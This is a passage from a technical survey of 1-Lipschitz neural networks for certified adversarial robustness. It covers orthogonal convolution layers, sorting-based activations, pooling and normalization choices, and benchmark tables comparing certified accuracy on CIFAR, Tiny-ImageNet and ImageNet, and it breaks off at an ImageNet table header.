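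Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT), by Xu and colleagues, returns the orthogonal matrix closest to V. It can produce every orthogonal matrix, since it leaves an orthogonal V unchanged. LOT does this at each frequency, approximating an inverse square root with Newton's method, which takes many steps and a lot of memory. The approximation can also fail when V stretches some directions far more than others. When Lai and colleagues replaced LOT's usual identity initialization with a standard random one, the resulting layer was not orthogonal, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

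Their own layer, the block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO), needs no iteration. V has fewer columns than rows, and Π = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the space that the columns span. The layer's matrix, I − 2Π, reverses every direction in that space and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. It is symmetric, and since projecting twice is the same as projecting once,

(I − 2Π)² = I − 4Π + 4Π = I,

which makes it orthogonal. If V has n columns, the layer inverts an n × n matrix at each frequency instead of a c × c one. In Lai and colleagues' measurements, BRO used less time and memory than LOT.

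A single BRO layer cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, it can produce reflections but not a quarter-turn, which takes two reflections in sequence. If V is square and invertible, the formula always gives −I, so n must be smaller than c. For layers that change the number of channels, Lai and colleagues build the matrix for the larger number and cut off the extra rows or columns.

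### Strides without rearranging

Most image classifiers use strides to shrink the image as it passes through the network. Emulating a stride of s by rearranging pixels multiplies the number of input channels by s². The computation needed to make a matrix orthogonal grows with the cube of its size, so constructing the emulated layer can take s⁶ times as much computation, or 64 times for a stride of 2.

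Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* with adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), which relies on a case where reshaping the kernel does work. When the stride equals the kernel size, the patches don't overlap, so the convolution applies the reshaped matrix to each patch separately and is orthogonal whenever that matrix is.

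On its own, this only gives kernels as wide as the stride. AOC therefore puts a BCOP kernel in front and merges the two:

K_AOC = K_RKO ⊛ K_BCOP.

The BCOP kernel has width k + 1 − s and the RKO kernel has width s, so the merged kernel has width k. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2 combines a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel with a 2 × 2 RKO kernel.

If one of the two parts preserves the length of every input and the other preserves only the length of gradients, their combination generally does neither. Setting the number of channels between them to the larger of cᵢ and ⌊cₒ/s²⌋, where cᵢ and cₒ are the numbers of input and output channels, guarantees that both parts preserve the length of inputs or both preserve the length of gradients.

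AOC also supports transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image, and grouped convolutions, which process sets of channels separately. Because it uses BCOP as a building block, it also cannot produce every orthogonal convolution.

Boissin and colleagues timed several methods in ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on 224 × 224 images in batches of 128.

| Convolution | Training time per batch | Training memory | Test time per batch |
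|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
| AOC | 239 ms | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
| BCOP | 389 ms | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 584 ms | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 664 ms | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |

AOC is faster than BCOP mainly because of better code. The original BCOP code merges the pieces of a kernel one after another in nested loops, while AOC merges many at once using ordinary convolution routines. AOC builds its kernel once per training update, whatever the batch size, so larger batches reduce the added time per image. With 512 images per batch, training took 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions.

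### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

All of these methods train free weights and convert them into orthogonal ones each time the weights change. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, doesn't need this conversion. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimizer moves them only within the set of orthogonal matrices, called the orthogonal manifold.

An ordinary gradient step would leave this set. Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to X. The part of the gradient that points along the manifold corresponds to the skew-symmetric matrix

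Ω = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX),

and the update with learning rate η is

X ← X · exp(−(η/2) Ω).

The exponential is orthogonal, so the new X is too. In practice, Hu and colleagues use a version of Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Their pseudocode leaves out the step that makes the update skew-symmetric, which the formula above includes. Without that step, the exponential would not generally be orthogonal.

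Computing a matrix exponential at every update is expensive, but the updates are small, so a few terms of the series are enough. Writing A for the matrix in the exponential, Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms by its Frobenius norm:

| Size of the update | Approximation of exp(A) |
|---|---|
| ‖A‖_F below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | add A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | add A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | compute the full exponential |

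The truncation error is easy to bound, because a skew-symmetric matrix only generates rotations in separate planes. For a rotation by a small angle θ, the shortest series stretches lengths by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8. The largest angle below the first threshold is 0.05/√2, which gives a stretch of about two parts in ten million. A thousand such updates could stretch lengths by a total of 0.02%. The two longer series instead shrink lengths, by at most about 0.08% per update.

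To stop these errors from accumulating, Hu and colleagues correct the weights after each epoch, or full pass through the training data. They compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replace X with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. The result is the orthogonal matrix closest to X. LOT also computes the closest orthogonal matrix, but does so at every update.

Hu and colleagues also adapt Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to where they were several updates earlier. The plain average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For instance, the average of the identity and a quarter-turn shrinks every vector to 0.71 of its length. They instead return to the earlier matrix, add up the exponents of the updates since then, and apply half of the total in one step.

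### Shifting channels instead of convolving

This optimizer works on square matrices, not convolution kernels. Brau and colleagues write that they know of no update that acts directly on a kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt gets around this by moving information between pixels with a fixed shift, which has no weights of its own. A LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

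Here X is the input, R and M are orthogonal matrices that act on the channels at each pixel, b is a bias and σ is a 1-Lipschitz activation. S moves one group of channels a pixel to the left, another to the right, another up and another down. By default, each group contains a sixteenth of the channels, so three quarters of the channels stay in place. Values that leave one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. Since S only rearranges values, it preserves length. p is a learned map that adds one value at each pixel, which helps the network distinguish positions.

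Without R, the same channels would move in every block. R and Rᵀ let the network learn which combinations of channels to move. RᵀSR is mathematically a convolution, although Hu and colleagues describe the design as convolution-free. The convolution's kernel has five nonzero positions in the shape of a plus sign, and each holds a projection onto one part of the channel space. BCOP's 1 × 2 piece works the same way, with one part staying in place and the other moving.

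The manifold update adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight matrix. A forward pass needs no Fourier transforms or complex numbers, so the network can train in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format. Hu and colleagues scaled it to two billion parameters. But the matrices must be square, so the number of channels stays the same throughout the main part of the network.

### A small single-channel kernel can only shift

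Hu and colleagues justify using shifts with a theorem about convolutions with one input channel, one output channel, a stride of 1 and wrap-around edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its k × k kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

One direction is clear, since shifting an image or flipping its sign doesn't change its length. The published proof of the other direction has a gap. It correctly shows that the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and that the entries themselves add up to 1 or −1. For a kernel with N nonzero entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives 1 ≤ N, but the proof treats this as an equality without justification and concludes that N = 1.

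The kernel (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) has three nonzero entries and meets both conditions. It is the kernel from the Cayley example, so it preserves the length of every signal on a ring of three pixels. The theorem as stated is therefore false for very small images, but it holds if each side of the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels long, or five pixels for a 3 × 3 kernel.

To prove this, suppose that a length-preserving kernel has at least two nonzero entries. Let a be the first and z the last, reading row by row from left to right. If a copy of the kernel is shifted so that its a lands on the original's z, the copy's other nonzero entries all come later in reading order, where the original has only zeros. The condition on the image size ensures that the copy doesn't also overlap the original by wrapping around. The inner product of the kernel and its copy is therefore a · z, which is not zero. This is a contradiction,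 because a length-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to each of its shifted copies. The kernel therefore has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 to preserve length.

The theorem rules out useful orthogonal versions of depthwise convolutions, which give each channel its own small kernel and are common in efficient image classifiers. Convolutions that mix channels have much more freedom, as BCOP's pieces show. The theorem does not apply to a single-channel Cayley layer, because its kernel can cover the whole image. A single-channel SOC layer on a large image cannot be exactly orthogonal, because stopping the series early leaves a small kernel with several nonzero entries.

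### Strides and edges that rule out orthogonality

Boissin and colleagues cite Achour and colleagues (2022) for the rule that no orthogonal kernel exists when the stride is larger than the kernel. Some pixels then fall between the patches and never affect the output, so the layer cannot preserve the length of every input. But the rule is too broad if "orthogonal" includes layers that preserve only the length of gradients. For example, a 1 × 1 kernel with a stride of 2 can keep every second pixel in each direction, and backpropagation through it preserves length. When the stride exceeds the kernel size k, a layer that preserves gradient length exists as long as cₒ is at most cᵢk².

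Padding is a more common obstacle. The constructions above are exactly orthogonal only when the image wraps around, which mixes its left edge with its right, but most networks pad with zeros instead. If an image's only nonzero value is in the middle, every kernel entry contributes to the output, whereas if that value is at the border, some contributions fall outside the image and are lost. The output can have the same length in both cases only if the entries that produce the lost contributions are zero. Every off-centre entry loses its contribution at some border pixel, so a zero-padded convolution whose output is the same size as its input can preserve length only if its kernel is effectively 1 × 1.

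Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros, apply the wrap-around convolution and crop the result. This keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz but loses the small part of the signal that has moved into the margin. For ImageNet, they keep the margin and shrink the larger output more strongly later in the network.

### Errors in published code

A layer that is orthogonal in theory may not be orthogonal when implemented. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that collects many of these layers and tests them. For 8 × 8 images, the tests build the full matrix of each convolution and check that all its singular values are close to 1. The largest difference allowed is between 0.0001 and 0.005, depending on the method.

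The tests uncovered an error in Singla and Feizi's published code for the Householder activation, which reflects pairs of channel values. According to Boissin and colleagues, the code omitted a factor of 1/√2, so the activation had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. With one such activation in the network, a certified radius calculated with a constant of 1 could be 41% too large. Adding the missing factor brought all the singular values to within 0.00001 of 1.

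They also point out that the proof for SOC assumes wrap-around edges, while the code pads with zeros, and they say the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine. The mismatch is harmless for the original version of SOC, which computes the series one convolution at a time. With a centred kernel of odd width, zero padding is equivalent to deleting the same rows and columns from the matrix of a larger wrap-around convolution. A skew-symmetric matrix remains skew-symmetric after such a deletion, so its exponential is still orthogonal. The only remaining errors come from rounding and from cutting the series short.

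Orthogonium's version of SOC merges the series terms into one explicit kernel after each update, so the network performs one convolution instead of several and stores fewer intermediate results. The merged kernel is larger than the original, which limits the gain in speed. With zero padding, the convolution also loses some of the input's norm at the edges, as it would with any kernel wider than one pixel.

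## Why do these networks replace ReLU, pooling and batch normalization?

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of gradients, but activations and pooling layers can shorten them. When they do, the network responds to its input more weakly than the 1-Lipschitz constraint allows, and its margins shrink. Batch normalization, shortcuts and attention can instead stretch distances, which breaks the certificate.

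### How ReLU shortens gradients

Wherever ReLU sets a negative value to zero, it also sets the gradient to zero during backpropagation. If those positions account for half of the gradient's squared length, the gradient shrinks to 1/√2 of its length, and ten such layers shrink it to 1/32. A network whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 cannot make up for this with larger weights, as an ordinary network can.

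A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the absolute value if each layer's weights have norm at most 1. Without that constraint, it can compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Both layers have norm √2, and scaling them down to norm 1 halves the output to |x|/2. No other choice of weights gives a larger multiple of |x| under the constraint. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero, while the network's slope changes only when units switch on or off, by a total of at most Σ|vᵢwᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖ · ‖w‖ ≤ 1, where w and v are the weights of the two layers.

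Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018) that adding layers cannot fully solve the problem. Their theorem covers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that are elementwise, non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

The proof starts at the output. Let w be the last layer's weights and dᵢ the slope of the activation at unit i, which lies between 0 and 1. The gradient enters the activation as w, with length at most 1, and leaves with entries dᵢwᵢ. Its squared length falls by

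Σᵢ (1 − dᵢ²) wᵢ².

The earlier layers cannot make up for this loss, so the final length can be 1 only if the sum is zero. Every unit that affects the output must therefore have slope 1 almost everywhere, which makes its activation linear. The last two linear layers then merge into one, and by the same argument the whole network reduces to a single linear layer. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear, so no such network can represent it.

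The same trade-off applies to a classifier, even though its gradient doesn't need to have length exactly 1. A ReLU that is always on preserves the gradient but adds no nonlinearity.

Anil and colleagues also proved that, for any activation, if a network of this kind has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, all its weight matrices can be made orthogonal without changing the function it computes. Orthogonal layers therefore don't rule out any of these functions, so the activation is the part to replace.

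### Sorting values instead of deleting them

Their replacement, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group. MaxMin uses groups of two:

MaxMin(x, y) = (max(x, y), min(x, y)).

MaxMin sorts each pair of values in descending order, turning (2, −1, 0.5, 3) into (2, −1, 3, 0.5). This only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. During backpropagation, each entry of the gradient returns to the position its value came from, which preserves the gradient's length too. MaxMin is nonlinear because the reordering depends on the input.

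With MaxMin, a network of two norm-1 layers can compute |x| exactly when both layers have weights (1, −1)/√2. The table shows each step for the input x = −3 in this network and in the ReLU network above, whose second layer has weights (1, 1)/√2.

| Step | MaxMin | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: after the first layer | (−2.12, 2.12) | (−2.12, 2.12) |
| After the activation | (2.12, −2.12) | (0, 2.12) |
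| Output | 3 | 1.5 |
| Backward: gradient before passing the activation | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| After passing the activation | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| Length of that gradient | 1 | 0.71 |
| Gradient at the input | −1 | −0.5 |

Because MaxMin swapped the two values in the forward pass, it swaps the two gradient entries in the backward pass, whereas ReLU sets one of them to zero.

Switching from ReLU to MaxMin doesn't rule out any functions if the network has enough channels. MaxMin can reproduce ReLU by sorting the pair (x, 0), whose maximum is ReLU(x), and adding zeros to a layer's output doesn't increase its norm. Sorting larger groups doesn't add expressive power, since a series of MaxMin layers can sort a whole list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. Sorting the whole list at once can represent some functions more compactly, but Anil and colleagues found it harder to train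 in many cases.

### ReLU and GroupSort in experiments

Anil and colleagues compared the activations on a task with a known best score. They trained single-output networks to maximize the difference between the output at the origin and the average output at distance 1 from it. A 1-Lipschitz function can score at most 1, and only a cone with slope 1 reaches that score.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
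|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU scores are close to one half, the limit calculated above for |x| with one hidden layer, and adding layers raised them only slightly.

Another experiment separated the effect of the activation from that of the linear layers. The networks estimated the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between real images and the output of an image generator. Every 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on this distance, so higher estimates are better. On CIFAR-10, networks with ReLU and spectral normalization gave an estimate of 1.12. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised it to 1.62, replacing spectral normalization with orthogonal layers raised it to 1.39, and doing both raised it to 2.08.

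They also trained handwritten-digit classifiers with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. At the training images, the singular values of the ReLU network's Jacobian ranged from about 4 to 8, while those of the GroupSort network were between 9 and 10. In the most tightly constrained ReLU networks, about 10% of the units were active on every image and so contributed no nonlinearity. Without a constraint, almost no units were active on more than 40% of the images.

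The differences in classification accuracy were much smaller. With orthogonal layers, a fully connected digit classifier had a test error of 1.25% with MaxMin and 1.54% with ReLU. These networks could have Lipschitz constants of up to 100, so they didn't need to use the permitted slope efficiently. On CIFAR-10, an unconstrained residual network reached 94.57% accuracy with MaxMin and 95.29% with ReLU. MaxMin helps most when a network needs steep slopes under a strict constraint, for example to produce large margins.

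### Learned reflections

Geometrically, MaxMin leaves points with x > y where they are and reflects the others across the line x = y. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, let the network learn the line. For a vector v of length 1, their Householder activation is

σ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and z − 2(vᵀz)v otherwise.

In practice, they apply it to pairs of channels, with one learned angle per pair, and initialize it as MaxMin.

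They also proved that if a continuous activation applies different orthogonal matrices on the two sides of a flat boundary through the origin, the matrices must differ by a reflection across that boundary. Continuity requires the matrices to agree on the boundary, and the only orthogonal maps that leave every boundary point in place are the identity and this reflection.

On CIFAR-10 with SOC layers, the learned reflections helped most in deep networks:

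| Layers | Clean, MaxMin | Clean, Householder | Certified at 36/255, MaxMin | Certified at 36/255, Householder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.78% | 76.30% | 59.18% | 60.12% |
| 20 | 76.90% | 76.99% | 61.87% | 61.76% |
| 40 | 71.63% | 73.24% | 54.39% | 58.12% |

Prach and Lampert (2023) point out in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that Householder and MaxMin networks can represent the same functions, so these gains probably come from easier training. The missing factor of 1/√2 that Boissin and colleagues found in published Householder code probably didn't affect the gains, because an error of that size in every layer would have inflated certified accuracy by far more than one point, even in the five-layer network.

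### Absolute values in a rotated basis

LipNeXt uses a simpler activation. Hu and colleagues define β-Abs as taking the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaving the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. For a pair (x, y):

1. Rotate the pair to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).
2. Take the absolute value of the first entry.
3. Rotate back, which gives ½(x + y + |x − y|) and ½(x + y − |x − y|).

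The activation outputs the maximum and the minimum of x and y. For example, rotating (1, 4) by 45° gives (−2.12, 3.54), taking the absolute value of the first coordinate gives (2.12, 3.54), and rotating back gives (4, 1). The orthogonal layers before and after the activation can absorb the two rotations.

Hu and colleagues tested several values of β in a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters:

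| Activation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% | 56.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% | 57.1% |
| β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% | 56.5% |

MaxMin and β-Abs with β = 0.5 have the same expressive power but differ by 0.2 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the further gain of 0.4 points from raising β to 0.75 is small. The pseudocode for β-Abs mistakenly calculates the number of affected channels from the image's height instead of its channel count, which would leave nearly all channels unchanged.

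### A function that MaxMin cannot express

Prach and Lampert found a simple 1-Lipschitz function that no network of MaxMin activations and 1-Lipschitz linear layers can express. Their N-function rises with slope 1 up to x = −½, falls with slope −1 until x = ½, and then rises with slope 1 again.

MaxMin is an absolute value in a rotated basis, so it is enough to prove this for absolute values. Suppose the first absolute value to have any effect folds the line at x₀, in a unit whose input has slope θ. The points x₀ − δ/2 and x₀ + δ/2 then have the same value in that unit, so the squared distance between them is at most (1 − θ²)δ². Later layers cannot increase this distance, so the network's outputs at these points differ by at most √(1 − θ²) · δ. But for large δ, the N-function rises by δ − 2 between them. Since θ is not zero, √(1 − θ²) is less than 1, so δ − 2 exceeds the bound when δ is large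 enough, which is a contradiction.

The proof relies on arbitrarily distant points, but training also failed on a short interval. Prach and Lampert trained small networks with AOL layers to fit the N-function between −3 and 3. After 1,000 passes through the data, the networks with MaxMin or absolute-value activations still fit it with visible errors.

The N-activation has the same shape as the N-function, with two learned turning points. Networks that use it can express every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable with finitely many pieces.

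This extra expressive power hardly helped with images. Prach and Lampert compared the N-activation with MaxMin in networks with AOL, CPL and SOC layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Across the nine combinations of layer and dataset, switching from MaxMin to the N-activation changed clean accuracy by −0.5 to +0.7 points. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose in seven of the nine, by at most 0.9 points. Initialization mattered much more. In the AOL network on CIFAR-10, the N-activation reached 72.9% clean accuracy when initialized to be equivalent to MaxMin, but only 65.3% when initialized as the identity. Prach and Lampert concluded that limited expressiveness matters little in practice, at least in this setup.

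### What the approximation theorems leave open

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set. The proof places two networks side by side and sorts their outputs to obtain the larger or smaller one. However, the theorem assumes a limit on the sum of absolute values in each row of most weight matrices, not on their spectral norm. The construction doesn't work for spectral norms because sending the same input to two layers of norm 1 can stretch it by √2. Anil and colleagues left that case open and reported that they had not found a function that such networks failed to approximate, but the N-function is now a candidate.

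ReLU can also work if the layer has a suitable shortcut. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks built from residual layers of the CPL type. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer x − 2WᵀReLU(Wx) swaps two values exactly when the second is larger, so it computes MaxMin. Their theorem leaves the norm of the network's first linear layer unrestricted and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. They also proved a version with explicit limits on every part, in which each layer needs only three more values than the input.

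These guarantees don't cover classifiers, which have one output per class. Approximating each class score separately makes each score 1-Lipschitz, but doesn't guarantee this for the whole list of scores. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, bounds the list's Lipschitz constant by the square root of the number of outputs, or about 3.16 for ten classes. The certified radius shrinks by less than this factor because it depends on only two scores at a time. If each score can change by up to ‖ε‖, the radius is margin/2 instead of margin/√2.

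The theorems also don't limit how large the network must be or show that training will find the right weights. Without a Lipschitz constraint, two layers are enough to approximate any continuous function. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) proved that three layers are enough for 1-Lipschitz functions if the activation sorts the whole layer, but Prach and Lampert list it among results for non-Euclidean norms. The version by Murari and colleagues with explicit limits uses the Euclidean norm, but it fixes the width and lets the depth grow.

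### Pooling

Pooling shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values. Average pooling over 2 × 2 patches has norm ½, so it halves the length of gradients. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each patch. Whether it preserves norms depends on the direction (forward or backward) and on whether the patches overlap, although Anil and colleagues say that it prevents norm preservation. With 2 × 2 patches that don't overlap, max pooling discards three of every four values on the forward pass but preserves the length of gradients on the backward pass. With 3 × 3 patches and a stride of 2, one pixel can be the largest in four overlapping patches, so max pooling can double distances.

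Prach and Lampert instead rearrange each 2 × 2 patch into separate channels, which loses no information. Trockman and Kolter do the same to emulate strides. Prach and Lampert's network drops half of its channels just before this step to limit the growth in their number.

At the end of the network, LipNeXt reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values. By the triangle inequality, this number cannot change by more than the channel does. The number's gradient with respect to the channel has length 1 unless the whole channel is zero.

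### Normalization and shortcuts

Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the factor is 1, distances in that channel grow tenfold. Both numbers are fixed after training, so the amount of stretching is known, but nothing keeps it at or below 1. Layer normalization, which transformers use, rescales the values within a single input and has no finite Lipschitz constant in its basic form. For example, it turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1), and the stretching grows without limit as the two values get closer together. Subtracting the mean without dividing never increases distances, because it is a projection.

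Many 1-Lipschitz networks have no normalization. Orthogonal layers already keep the overall size of the signal stable, but Prach and Lampert note that the lack of normalization and shortcuts makes initialization more important.

Adding an ordinary shortcut around a 1-Lipschitz layer raises the Lipschitz bound to 2, and Murari and colleagues point out that a tighter bound is hard to prove in general. The bound doubles with each such block, so it reaches 65,536 after 16 blocks. Parseval networks avoid this growth by using weighted averages, and CPL and SLL also avoid it.

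### Attention

Transformers represent an image as a list of tokens and use attention to combine information from different parts of the image. Each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. Brau and colleagues explain that these products make the layer's sensitivity unbounded.

Three one-dimensional tokens with values 0, s and −s are enough to show this. If all the learned weights are 1, the output for token i is

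Σⱼ exp(xᵢxⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ exp(xᵢxⱼ).

The derivative of the first token's output with respect to its own value is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Pixel values are bounded, so the Lipschitz constant for actual images is finite, but it can be far too large to give a useful certificate.

One alternative bases the attention weights on squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer, a transformer designed to be Lipschitz throughout, uses a scaled cosine similarity, replaces layer normalization with centering and weights its shortcuts. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. LipNeXt uses its fixed shifts instead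 of attention.

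## How large is the gap today?

On CIFAR-10, the best 1-Lipschitz network trained without extra data reaches 85.0% test accuracy, about 10 percentage points below an ordinary wide residual network. On CIFAR-100, the gap is about 21 points. On ImageNet, the best 1-Lipschitz network reaches 57.0%, about 19 points below ResNet-50 and 27 points below a strong convolutional network from 2022.

All three 1-Lipschitz figures belong to LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. LipNeXt is the newest architecture that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial. "Leading" here means the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A network can score higher on clean images by giving up certified accuracy, so clean accuracy and certified accuracy are each hard to interpret alone.

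### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The next two tables leave out networks trained on generated data. Lai and colleagues collected most of the older results, and Hu and colleagues repeated them beside their own. All accuracies are percentages.

**CIFAR-10**

| Year | Method | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | history |
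| 2021 | SOC | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | history |
| 2022 | LOT | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 | history |
| 2022 | CPL | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | history |
| 2022 | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | history |
| 2022 | SOC, later version | 40M | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 | history |
| 2023 | SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | history |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 | history |
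| 2025 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | recent |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | current |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | current |

**CIFAR-100**

| Year | Method | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21M | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 | history |
| 2021 | SOC | 27M | 47.8 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 15.8 | history |
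| 2022 | LOT | 18M | 48.8 | 35.2 | 24.3 | 16.2 | history |
| 2022 | CPL | 236M | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 | history |
| 2022 | AOL | 136M | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 | history |
| 2022 | SOC, later version | 40M | 51.8 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 18.5 | history |
| 2023 | SLL | 236M | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 | history |
| 2023 | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 | history |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83M | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 | history |
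| 2025 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 | recent |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 | current |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | current |

Lai and colleagues built BRONet from their BRO layers. *Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, and the rows above show a 2024 version with an improved training recipe. LiResNet's blocks compute x + Conv(x) and apply the activation only after the sum. Since the sum is linear, it equals a single convolution whose kernel has an extra 1 at the centre for each channel, and power iteration can estimate that convolution's norm directly. This avoids the loose bound for ordinary shortcuts, which is 1 plus the branch's Lipschitz constant. For instance, if the branch multiplies its input by −½, the sum halves every distance, but that bound is 1.5.

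LiResNet penalises its estimated Lipschitz constant in the loss rather than being 1-Lipschitz by construction. Its certificate uses the same kind of estimate. The tables include it because it was the strongest deterministic method for about two years and because BRONet and LipNeXt are based on its overall layout.

Between 2021 and 2026, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.6% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 61.4% to 73.2%, so each improved without lowering the other. The clean error rate fell by 41% on CIFAR-10 and by 25% on CIFAR-100, where it went from 56.7% to 42.6%.

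Much of the most recent improvement comes from model size. LipNeXt's gain of about four points in clean accuracy came with a fourfold increase in parameters. The version with 64 million parameters, about as many as BRONet, has lower clean accuracy than BRONet, by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is higher by 0.6 and 1.1 points. Hu and colleagues describe this smaller model as ahead of earlier work "by clear margins", which fits its certified accuracy at larger radii but not its clean accuracy.

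Different networks also lead at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0% and SLL 47.1%, both higher than every later network in the table. Their clean accuracy is low, but their certified accuracy falls relatively little as the radius grows. AOL loses 22.6 points between radius zero and 108/255, while the larger LipNeXt loses 41.7.

### Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet

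Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

| Year | Method | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SLL | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 | history |
| 2023 | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 | history |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83M | 40.9 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 8.9 | history |
| 2025 | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 | recent |
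| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 | current |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | current |

LipNeXt's lead is clearer here than on the CIFAR datasets. Even its smaller model beats BRONet at every radius and on clean images, with fewer parameters.

Deterministic methods could not certify robustness on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, until 2023, when Hu, Zou and colleagues certified 14.2% of its images at radius 1. The table also includes some networks trained on generated images, because several of the main ImageNet comparisons depend on them.

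| Year | Method | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified | Status |
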